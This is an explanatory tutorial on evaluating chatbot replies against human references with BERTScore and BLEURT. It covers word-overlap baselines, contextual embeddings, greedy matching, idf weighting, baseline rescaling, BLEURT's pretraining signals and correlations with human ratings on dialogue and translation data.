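# Scoring chatbot replies against a human reference with BERTScore and BLEURT

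## What it means to score a reply against a reference

BERTScore and BLEURT are automatic metrics for computer-generated text. Each compares a program's output with a reference that a person wrote for the same purpose and returns a number for how close they are. Both rely on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018 and that turns text into lists of numbers, or on a related model. Their developers had mainly translation in mind. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tested BERTScore on translated sentences and image captions, and Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) tested BLEURT on translated sentences and on sentences generated from structured data. In those tasks a good output stays close to the reference, because the input largely fixes what the output has to convey. In conversation, the input constrains the reply less. Researchers use the metrics on chatbots anyway, since scores are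 inexpensive to compute and human ratings are slow to collect, but it is far from obvious how much of the scores' value carries over.

### The task, with one example

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines scoring a reply as a function, $f(c, r, g) \rightarrow s$. The context $c$ is the conversation before the reply, the candidate $r$ is the chatbot's reply, the reference $g$ is what a person wrote at the same point, and $s$ is the score. A reference-free metric computes $s$ from $c$ and $r$ alone. BERTScore and BLEURT compare $r$ with $g$ and do not use $c$.

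Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My sister is visiting on Saturday and she doesn't eat meat. Where should we have dinner?" The reference reply, from a person, is "Try the Indian place, it has great vegetarian food." Three chatbots produce these candidates:

| Name | Candidate reply | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Go to the Indian restaurant, they do lovely meat-free dishes." | Good, with the same meaning as the reference |
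| Risotto reply | "Why not cook at home? Mushroom risotto is easy." | Good, with a different meaning |
| Steak reply | "Try the steak place, it has great grilled food." | Fluent, and wrong for this guest |

Anyone who has read the question would rate the paraphrase and the risotto reply highly and the steak reply poorly. A metric has to produce the same ratings by comparing each reply with the reference.

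### Counting shared words

The early metrics counted matching words. BLEU, which IBM researchers invented in 2001 for machine translation, computes the fraction of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. ROUGE comes from automatic summarisation, and one version of it measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR pairs up the words of the two texts and accepts shared stems and synonyms as well as exact matches.

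Researchers used word-counting metrics because they are instant. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) points out that researchers cannot wait days for human raters each time they make a small change to a model. The survey also found that these metrics stayed popular even though many studies showed they agreed only weakly with human judgement, because nobody had a feasible alternative. Chatbot researchers adopted them along with the methods of machine translation. One 2011 system treated replying as translating a context into a reply, and its makers scored it with BLEU.

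Counting shared words gives a bad result on the dinner question. Ignoring punctuation, the steak reply shares seven of its nine words with the reference, the paraphrase shares two of its ten, and the risotto reply shares none. BLEU-2, which combines single words and pairs of words, is 0.62 for the steak reply, 0.15 for the paraphrase and 0 for the risotto reply. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from outside dialogue, where BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" against the reference "people like foreign cars".

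### From words to vectors

To match "restaurant" with "place", a program has to compare something other than spelling. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and builds rarer words by combining them. Each token then gets an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). Training adjusts the embeddings so that tokens with similar uses have similar vectors.

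Older methods such as Word2Vec gave every word one fixed vector, so "place" had the same vector in "the Indian place" and in "in the first place". An encoder such as BERT, or its better-trained successor RoBERTa, processes the whole sentence together and gives each token a contextual embedding, a vector that depends on the words around it. The context is the rest of the sentence, and it includes earlier turns of the conversation only if they are fed in too. BERT learned to produce these embeddings largely by predicting hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. In the larger version of BERT, each vector has 1,024 numbers.

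Cosine similarity says how far two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at a right angle, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

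### Checking a metric against people

None of this shows that a metric is any good. The usual test is to have people rate a set of replies and then to compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how near the points lie to a straight line. With metric scores $x_k$ and human ratings $z_k$, it is

$$\rho_P = \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})(z_k - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (z_k - \bar{z})^2}}$$

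where the bars mark averages. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order matters. Suppose raters give the paraphrase 5 out of 5, the risotto reply 4 and the steak reply 1, and take the share of words in common with the reference (0.20, 0 and 0.78) as the metric. Pearson's correlation is −0.88 and Spearman's is −0.50. Pearson's is worse because the reply with by far the lowest rating also has by far the highest overlap, and ranks hide the size of both gaps. Three replies are of course too few to judge a metric by.

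A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on whether it is computed over replies or over chatbots. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for chatbot $i$'s reply to context $j$, and $z_{ij}$ the human rating of that reply. Turn-level correlation compares $x_{ij}$ with $z_{ij}$ across all replies. System-level correlation first averages each chatbot's scores and ratings over contexts, then compares those averages across chatbots. Picking out a chatbot's bad replies requires a high turn-level correlation. A somewhat low one may be acceptable for ranking chatbots, since errors on single replies may cancel in the average.

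System-level correlations look stronger than the evidence warrants because they rest on so few points. Two of the datasets in Yeh and colleagues' study have replies from only two chatbots, so every metric's system-level correlation on them is exactly 1 or −1, as it must be with two points. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares twelve ways of computing the correlation, using 32 metrics and six sets of human ratings. Which metrics ranked highest depended on the method. Measures that pooled all individual outputs, as turn-level correlation does, were best at telling metrics apart and most stable when the researchers split the data in half, while system-level measures were worst at both.

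### The 2016 test on Twitter and Ubuntu

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) made chatbot researchers take the problem seriously. The study used casual exchanges from Twitter and technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. The researchers took 20 contexts from each source and gave each context five replies: a random utterance from elsewhere in the data, the outputs of three chatbots, and a reply that a person had written. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others.

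Besides the word-overlap metrics they tried several that use fixed word vectors. The embedding average compares the mean vector of one reply with the mean vector of the other. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other reply and averages the similarities, which makes it a close relative of BERTScore. These are the turn-level Spearman correlations:

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
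|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per source, a correlation below about 0.2 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so no metric had a detectable correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. The raters agreed closely with each other, so a vague task doesn't explain this result. The replies also ranged from random utterances to human writing, and such a wide spread in quality normally makes it easier for a metric to rank replies roughly correctly.

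BLEU-2 had the best correlation with human ratings on Twitter, at 0.36. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" lowered it to 0.20, so a good part of the agreement had come from words that carry little meaning. BLEU-4 has a Spearman correlation of 0.34 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.14. Nearly all its scores were practically zero, and their ranking came from a small smoothing constant in the formula. Length also affected BLEU-1, which averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for the rest, while the human ratings of the two groups hardly differed.

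The paper's most useful warning is that a metric can separate two chatbots clearly without showing which one gives better replies. On the Ubuntu corpus, the embedding average gave one neural chatbot 0.650 and a simple word-frequency method 0.536, each with a margin of error of 0.003. But on that corpus the embedding average had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies, so the gap was not evidence that the neural chatbot's replies were better.

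The study is small and old, with 40 contexts, raters from one department, and chatbots much weaker than today's. But its explanation of why the metrics failed has lasted.

### Many good replies to one conversation

Liu and colleagues give the example of two friends planning their evening. One suggests a film. The recorded answer, which serves as the reference, is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are reasonable, but they have no word in common, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. They also differ in meaning, since the reference turns the film down and the chatbot accepts.

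One conversation allows many good replies that differ in wording and in meaning, which is called the one-to-many problem. Translation has a milder version of it, because a sentence has many good translations but they should all mean roughly the same. Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, argue that a reply depends on things the conversation doesn't contain, such as the speaker's hobbies. Their data from recorded telephone calls gives a rough idea of how much replies can vary. For each context, they searched other calls on the same topic for replies that would also fit, and ended up with about seven extra replies. The acceptable replies to a single context covered an average of 4.2 different dialogue acts, which are the jobs a turn can do, such as asking a question or agreeing.

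With only one reference, a metric can score a dull reply above a good one. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a conversation about a burglary, where the reference is "When was the break-in?" A word-overlap metric may penalise "Was anything stolen?" because it is a different question, though also a sensible one. "I don't know" may score well because its words are common. Extra references reduce this problem, but Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, consider it infeasible to collect enough to cover the possible replies.

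How serious the problem is depends on the conversation. It probably affects both opinion questions, such as who makes the best Caesar salad, and task questions, such as how to make one, although *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) holds that task questions avoid it. Caesar salad has more than one decent recipe, and the metrics did worse on the Ubuntu conversations, which were mostly about solving technical problems, than on Twitter. Liu and colleagues suspected that the right answers contained technical words the chatbots seldom produced, or that Ubuntu replies vary even more than tweets. The dinner question falls in between because the sister's diet rules out the steak reply but still allows the risotto.

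### What BERTScore and BLEURT changed

BERTScore replaced exact word matches with cosine similarity between contextual embeddings, so a token can match another with a similar meaning. BLEURT is a BERT model trained to predict, from a candidate and a reference, the rating a person would give.

Both changes are aimed at paraphrase and should help with it, since "restaurant" can now count towards "place". They do much less for the one-to-many problem, because even a perfect comparison would find that the risotto reply differs from the reference. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several people, lists BERTScore with BLEU and ROUGE among the metrics that often penalise appropriate replies for diverging from the reference.

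Neither metric takes the context as input, so a bad reply can also score well. In one Twitter exchange from the 2016 study, a person says they have never felt sadder and thanks a friend for caring. The candidate reply includes "i 'm just so happy for you". The word-vector metrics scored it highly and people did not. Liu and colleagues thought this was probably because "happy" lies close to "welcome", a word in the reference. Contextual embeddings are better vectors, but they still come only from the candidate and the reference. In the dinner example, the only information BERTScore and BLEURT have about the sister's diet is the word "vegetarian" in the reference. If the reference had been only "Try the Indian place", neither metric would have had any information that makes the steak reply wrong.

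## Computing BERTScore

BERTScore computes a grid of similarities between the tokens of a candidate and a reference, then averages the highest similarity for each token. Once the encoder has produced the token vectors, the arithmetic for a short reply can be done by hand. Most of the decisions that change a score are made outside that arithmetic, such as which encoder to use and whether to give rare words more weight.

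### From two replies to a grid of similarities

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about its favourite hobby. The reference reply is "I love hiking" and the candidate is "I enjoy long walks". The program first splits each text into tokens with the encoder's own tokeniser. In this example every word is one token, and a punctuation mark would be a token too. RoBERTa's tokeniser also produces extra tokens for double spaces, so Zhang and colleagues recommend in the notes to their code that users delete the extra spaces first.

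The encoder then processes the two texts separately, so the vector for "walks" depends on "I enjoy long" but not on the reference. Each layer of the encoder recomputes every token's vector from the vectors in the layer below, so every token has one vector per layer. BERTScore takes the vectors from a single layer and scales them to length 1. The cosine similarity of two tokens is then the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in their vectors.

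Computing this for every pair of tokens gives a grid. The similarities here are invented, with the reference tokens in the rows and the candidate tokens in the columns:

| | I | enjoy | long | walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **love** | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| **hiking** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

BERTScore then uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other sentence. The largest number in the first row is 0.95, so "I" is matched with "I". "Love" is matched with "enjoy" (0.90) and "hiking" with "walks" (0.84). The average of these three numbers is the recall, which measures how much of the reference has a counterpart in the candidate. Precision is the average of the largest number in each column, and measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,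 which is closer to the lower value.

Write $g_1, \dots, g_m$ for the vectors of the reference tokens and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for those of the candidate tokens. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(g_i, r_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(g_i, r_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example,

$$R = \frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.84}{3} = 0.897, \qquad P = \frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.66 + 0.84}{4} = 0.838, \qquad F_1 = 0.866$$

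Precision is lower than recall because of "long". The reference has nothing like it, and its best match is "hiking" at 0.66.

In greedy matching, one token can be the partner of several others, which might make the score too generous. Here "hiking" is the best match for both "long" and "walks". MoverScore, a metric from the same year, instead moves all of one text's tokens onto the other's over the smallest total distance. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching with the same encoder on translations into English from seven languages. Greedy matching agreed better with human ratings than MoverScore's single-word version for all seven languages, although the differences were small (0.717 against 0.699 for Chinese, for example). When they added MoverScore's other refinements to both kinds of matching, neither was consistently better. Greedy matching is also simpler, which seems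 a good enough reason to keep it.

BERTScore programs can give different scores for the same pair of replies, partly because they handle the markers that the encoder adds at the start and end of each text differently. The official code gives these markers no weight of their own, but according to SpeechBrain, a toolkit for speech processing, it lets ordinary words match them. SpeechBrain's own version doesn't allow this by default.

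### The encoder and the layer

Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders and chose RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, for English. They used a Chinese BERT for Chinese and a multilingual BERT for other languages.

The choice of encoder makes a moderate difference. On translations from Czech in the 2017 data of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, the sentence-level Pearson correlation between F1 and human ratings was 0.654 with the 12-layer BERT, 0.710 with RoBERTa-large, and 0.722 with a RoBERTa-large that had extra training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation for sentence-level BLEU was 0.435. Switching from matching words to comparing vectors therefore improved the correlation much more than switching between good encoders did.

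The official package supports about 130 models. Its notes recommend a newer encoder, DeBERTa-xlarge with the same extra training, for the best agreement with human ratings. The default for English is still RoBERTa-large, presumably to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Two people who both report "BERTScore" may therefore have used different encoders, in which case their scores aren't comparable. Changing the encoder can also change which of two chatbots scores higher, as a later section discusses.

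The software version also matters. According to release notes reproduced by the Python security company Safety, an update to the library that supplies the encoders changed how RoBERTa's tokeniser handled the space before a sentence, and BERTScore's correlation with human ratings fell until the developers restored the old setting.

For each encoder, Zhang and colleagues computed F1 with every layer on the 2016 WMT data and kept the layer that correlated best with the human ratings. This gave layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT and layer 7 of 24 for XLNet-large. For every model, the correlation dropped markedly in the last layers. Earlier research had also found that middle layers work better for tasks that depend on meaning, probably because training shapes the last layers for the narrower task of predicting words.

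Layer 17 is therefore the best layer for judging translations into English. It may well suit chatbot replies too, but the paper has no evidence on that. Anyone with a few hundred rated replies could repeat the search, since the package has a setting for the layer and instructions for tuning it.

### Precision, recall or F1

The package returns precision, recall and F1, and which one agrees best with human judgments depends on the task. In translation, the best score varied, but F1 was reliable throughout, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it.

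The results were very different for image captions. This test compared scores for twelve systems from a 2015 captioning competition with the share of each system's captions that people judged at least as good as a person's. The correlation with that share was 0.888 for recall, −0.105 for precision and 0.322 for F1. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people prefer captions that mention the main objects in the picture, and a missing object directly lowers recall. In a third test, on shortened versions of longer texts, recall agreed best with ratings of meaning (0.64) and precision with ratings of grammar (0.47), with F1 in between on both.

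A chatbot that answers the question and then adds three useful sentences keeps its recall but loses precision, because the reference has no counterpart for the extra sentences. Many people would prefer the longer reply, but precision is the better guide for those who would find it tiresome. F1 is a sensible default. Calculating it also gives precision and recall, and comparing these shows whether a difference between two chatbots comes mostly from the length of their replies.

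### Weighting rare words

The formulas above weight every token equally, including full stops, which visibly affects the scores of short replies. Suppose both texts in the hiking example also ended with a full stop, and the two full stops had a similarity of 0.97. With the rest of the grid unchanged, recall would rise from 0.897 to 0.915, precision from 0.838 to 0.864 and F1 from 0.866 to 0.889, though the candidate would be no closer in meaning.

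Inverse document frequency, or idf, is a standard way to give common tokens less weight. With $M$ reference texts in the test set, the weight of a token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right)$$

and recall becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(g_i)\,\max_j \cos(g_i, r_j)}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(g_i)}$$

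Here $\mathrm{idf}(g_i)$ is the weight of the token whose vector is $g_i$. Precision is weighted in the same way, using the candidate's tokens. If a test set has 1,000 references, with "I" in 500, "love" in 50 and "hiking" in 10, the weights are 0.69, 3.00 and 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Recall falls from 0.897 to 0.871 because the weakest of the three matches, between "hiking" and "walks", now has the largest weight.

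The weights come from the references alone, so they are the same for every chatbot in a comparison. But a candidate may contain words that occur in no reference. Zhang and colleagues add one to the counts so that the logarithm is defined for such words, which then get the largest weight. In the dinner example of the previous section, "risotto" could easily be such a word. A good reply that differs in content from the reference would then lose precision mainly through the words that make it different.

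The evidence for idf weighting is mixed. On image captions, it raised the correlation between recall and human judgments from 0.888 to 0.917. On translation, it helped a little, and only in some cases. The developers left it off by default and warn that the weights become unreliable when the set of references is small. In a test set of 50 replies, most of the informative words will occur once and so get the same weight, whether or not they are rare in ordinary English. For a chatbot comparison of that size, it's better to leave idf off.

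### Why unrelated texts score high, and rescaling

An F1 of 0.866 is ordinary for BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, even though the scale ends at 1. Zhang, Kishore and Wu note in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that scores from this model often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. Two unrelated sentences can easily score above 0.8.

Part of the reason probably lies in the vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the cause is the geometry that encoders learn. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a part $c$ that all tokens share and a part $d$ of its own, and that the own parts are at right angles to $c$ and to one another. The similarity of two unrelated tokens is then

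$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|d\|^2}$$

If the shared part of each token's vector is twice as long as the token's own part, two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of 4/5, or 0.8.

Greedy matching adds to the effect, since it keeps only the best match for each token. The twelve similarities in the hiking example average 0.65, but recall is 0.897. Greedy matching also raises the scores of unrelated texts, because the best of several poor matches is still better than a typical one. It favors long texts too, because each token of the other text has more possible matches.

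Baseline rescaling makes the numbers easier to read. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and computed the average BERTScore of these unrelated pairs. (The paper mentions a million pairs and the note half a million.) This average is the baseline $b$, and the rescaled score is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - b}{1 - b}$$

A score equal to the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. A pair that scores lower than the average unrelated pair gets a negative score. With an invented baseline of 0.80, the F1 of 0.866 in the hiking example becomes 0.066/0.20, or 0.33. Each encoder and layer has separate baselines for precision, recall and F1. In the official code's example, a raw F1 of 0.959 from RoBERTa-large becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

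Rescaling can't change which chatbot is ahead. If chatbot A has an average score of $\bar{x}_A$ and chatbot B has $\bar{x}_B$, the difference after rescaling is

$$\hat{x}_A - \hat{x}_B = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{1 - b}$$

Since $b$ is less than 1, rescaling doesn't change which chatbot scores higher. With a baseline of 0.80, averages of 0.88 and 0.86 become 0.40 and 0.30. The margin and the random variation in the scores both become five times as large, so the evidence that A is better is unchanged. Correlations with human ratings don't change either, but percentage comparisons do. Chatbot A's score is 2% higher than B's before rescaling and 33% higher after it, so it would be meaningless to call A "a third better".

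All of this holds as long as both chatbots' scores come from the same encoder and layer. Rescaling puts scores from different encoders in a similar range, but it doesn't make them interchangeable.

Rescaling is off by default in the official package and in string2string, a Python library that adapts the official code. A published score of 0.35 is almost certainly rescaled and one of 0.90 probably isn't, but for scores in between it can be hard to tell if the report doesn't state the setting.

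The baseline also comes from web sentences, which differ from chatbot replies. Two short replies such as "Yes, I think so" and "No, I don't think so" share most of their words whatever the conversations were about. A rescaled score of 0.2 may therefore be no higher than a reply to another conversation would get. One can check this by scoring each candidate against the reference from a different, randomly chosen conversation and averaging the scores. The package accepts custom baselines, so this average can replace the published one.

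### Several references and long replies

When a test set has several references for each context, BERTScore compares the candidate with each of them and keeps the highest score. Zhang and colleagues did this for image captions, which had about five references each. The string2string code takes the highest precision, recall and F1 separately. The precision can therefore come from one reference and the recall from another, and the reported F1 may not be the harmonic mean of the two.

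Taking the highest score across references suits conversation, since a reply only has to resemble one of the good answers. It also means an extra reference can raise a reply's score but never lower it. A chatbot scored against five references per context has an advantage over one scored against a single reference, so both need the same set.

BERT and RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens at a time, including a start and an end marker, so the official code cuts off anything after the first 510 tokens. This hardly matters for the short exchanges in older dialogue datasets, but modern chatbots often write answers of several hundred words, and an error in the last paragraph of such an answer may not affect the score. The developers suggest XLNet for longer texts. A newer package, modern-bert-score, uses ModernBERT by default, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Either model changes the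 scale of the scores, and neither has been tested as much as RoBERTa-large.

### The original tests

The paper's headline figure of 363 systems is made up of 351 translation systems and the twelve captioning systems. Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on shortened texts and on distinguishing paraphrases from non-paraphrases, but not on dialogue.

The paraphrase test deliberately included difficult pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". It measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions, BLEU reached 0.707 and BERTScore's F1 reached 0.761. On the difficult pairs, BLEU fell to 0.527 and F1 to 0.685. BERTScore is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, even though it matches tokens regardless of position,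 because its contextual embeddings carry some information about order.

The main evidence is from the 2018 WMT data. These are the results for translation into English, with F1 computed without idf:

| Translated from | Systems | BLEU, system level | F1, system level | BLEU, sentence level | F1, sentence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
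| Estonian | 14 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

The system-level columns contain Pearson correlations. BLEU already did so well there that BERTScore had little room to improve on it. The sentence-level columns, the counterpart of turn-level correlation in dialogue, contain Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of translations that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. BERTScore was clearly better than BLEU in every row of these columns, which is the strongest result in the paper. Sellam and colleagues later used BERTScore as one of the signals for training BLEURT.

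The sentence-level correlations are still modest in absolute terms. A Kendall correlation of 0.264 for Chinese means that F1 put about 63% of the pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 59% for BLEU and 50% for random guessing. For German, F1 agreed with the raters on about 78% of pairs. So even in translation, the BERTScore of a single output is weak evidence of its quality.

A metric can also have a high system-level correlation and still be poor at finding the best of many similar systems. Zhang and colleagues created 10,000 artificial systems for each language pair by randomly choosing one real system's translation for each sentence. They then repeatedly drew 100 of these systems and checked whether the one the metric scored highest was also the one raters scored highest. F1 picked the right system in 82% of the draws for German but only 17.5% for Czech, although its correlation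 across the artificial Czech systems was 0.978. This matters for someone improving a chatbot in small steps, who often has to choose among similar versions.

The only failure is in the Turkish row, where F1 had a system-level correlation of 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657. Recall had 0.054 and precision 0.791, while YiSi-1, another metric that compares word vectors, reached 0.958. There were only five systems, so a single badly placed one can distort the correlation. The choice of encoder also made a large difference. On the same translations, F1 had a correlation of 0.949 with the smaller BERT and 0.280 with the smaller RoBERTa.

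Weighting with idf raised the correlation of F1 for the five Turkish systems from 0.499 to 0.826, but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.453 across the 10,000 artificial systems. The paper's significance test did not find 0.499 to be worse than the best metric's result, because five systems gave it too little data to separate a good metric from a bad one.

At the sentence level, with about 9,000 pairs, BERTScore did twice as well as BLEU on Turkish. The collapse is therefore more likely due to the small size of the comparison where it appeared than to a problem with Turkish.

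## Computing BLEURT

Google researchers trained BLEURT on ratings that people had given to translations. It computes a score in a single pass through the network, with no rule for matching tokens, so the score depends mostly on its training. BERTScore, by contrast, matches tokens by a fixed rule, and its developers used human ratings only to choose a layer of the encoder.

### From two texts to one number

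In the hiking example, the reference was "I love hiking" and the candidate "I enjoy long walks". BLEURT joins the two texts into one sequence, reference first, with markers at the start, between the texts and at the end. The encoder processes the whole sequence together, so the vector for "walks" depends on "hiking" as well as on "I enjoy long". BERTScore encodes the two texts separately and compares their vectors afterwards.

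From the encoder's output BLEURT uses one vector, the one for the start marker. The marker has no meaning of its own, so training can turn its vector into a summary of how the two texts relate. A linear layer converts this summary vector $v$ into the score $x$:

$$x = w \cdot v + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $v$, and $b$ is a single number. With the larger version of BERT, $w$ has 1,024 weights. For example, if the summary vector $v$ were (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), $w$ were (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and $b$ were 0.1, the score would be 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4.

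The weights come from training on $N$ pairs of texts with human ratings $z_k$. Training lowers the average squared difference between ratings and scores:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - x_k)^2$$

If raters gave two candidates 0.8 and 0.2 and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.3, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, and the loss is their mean, 0.025. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and all the encoder's weights to reduce this loss. When similar pairs have very different ratings, predicting the average rating minimizes the loss, so BLEURT scores tend to be less spread out than the human ratings.

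BLEURT's network scores an exact copy of the reference like any other candidate, so the copy isn't guaranteed a score of 1. Swapping the candidate and the reference can also change the score. BERTScore gives an exact copy a score of 1, and its F1 (without idf weighting) stays the same after a swap.

### Warming up on altered Wikipedia sentences

Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated translations to train on for their first test, which used WMT data from 2017. A model trained on so few examples may do badly on texts unlike them. *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* (Sellam and Parikh, 2020) describes two ways this can happen. In domain drift, the new texts are about other things or in another style. In quality drift, the new texts are better than the training data, as one expects when systems improve.

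Their remedy was an extra stage of training between BERT's ordinary training and the training on ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions of them by three methods:

- Mask-filling hides up to 15 words, either scattered or in a row, and lets BERT fill the gaps. "Try the Indian place" might become "Try the Italian place", which is fluent and has a different meaning.
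- Back-translation uses a translation program to turn the sentence into another language and back into English. The result is usually a paraphrase, such as "Try the Indian restaurant", and sometimes contains the kind of mistake that real translation systems make.
- Word dropping deletes random words from some of the altered sentences. It prepares the model for outputs that break off early or are nearly empty.

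Six and a half million pairs are far too many for people to rate, so the researchers gave each pair a set of automatic labels, which they call signals. There are nine:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared runs of words |
| ROUGE | Shared runs of words, as precision, recall and F-score |
| BERTScore | Token similarity, as precision, recall and F1 |
| Four back-translation likelihoods | How probable one sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other, through French and through German, in both directions |
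| Entailment | The probabilities that the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | Whether back-translation or mask-filling produced the altered sentence |

The back-translation likelihood needs some explanation. Let $o$ be the original sentence and $a$ the altered one. A translation program finds the most probable French translation of $o$, which we can call $f$. A second program, from French to English, then gives the probability that $f$ translates into $a$. The signal is

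$$\frac{\log P(a \mid f)}{|a|}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$. Dividing by the length keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they are long. If $a$ means the same as $o$, it should be a plausible translation of $f$ even when it shares few words with $o$.

Each signal has its own linear layer. All of these layers take the same summary vector as input, so it has to contain enough information to predict word overlap, token similarity, paraphrase and contradiction at once. The total loss is a weighted sum of the nine signals' losses. This stage ran for 800,000 steps, and most of the benefit came in the first 400,000 (about two passes through the data).

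To find out which signals mattered, the researchers trained BLEURT on one signal at a time and then on all but one, and tested each version on the 2017 translations. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods improved agreement with human ratings, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. The researchers kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway, in case they follow human ratings on some future task. Their search for the best weights couldn't lower the weight of these two alone, because they shared a single weight with BERTScore. The test suggests that BLEURT would do better without this training on word overlap.

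### Training on human ratings

In the last stage, the researchers trained the model on human ratings of translations from earlier years of WMT. Google Research explains in the notes published with the code that most of these ratings record how strongly raters agreed that the output adequately expressed the meaning of the reference. It adds that the ratings also depend heavily on fluency, and that the altered sentences further blur the distinction between meaning and fluency. A BLEURT score therefore predicts how closely a translation judge would say the candidate matches the reference, with some credit for fluent English.

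The developers had about 260,000 ratings available in 2020, all of news text. The raters saw no conversations and were not asked whether the text was helpful or a sensible thing to say.

### BLEURT and BERTScore on translation

Sellam and colleagues compared the metrics on translations into English from three years of WMT data. For each year, they trained BLEURT only on ratings from earlier years. The table has averages over seven source languages. DARR is a version of Kendall's correlation that ignores pairs of translations whose ratings are less than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, since the order of such pairs may be due to chance.

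| Year | Correlation | Sentence-level BLEU | BERTScore with BERT | BERTScore with RoBERTa | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pearson | 0.475 | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.818 |
| 2017 | Kendall | 0.324 | 0.533 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| 2018 | Kendall | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.329 | 0.356 |
| 2018 | DARR | 0.232 | 0.357 | 0.371 | 0.381 |
| 2019 | Kendall | 0.227 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.338 |
| 2019 | DARR | 0.223 | 0.321 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

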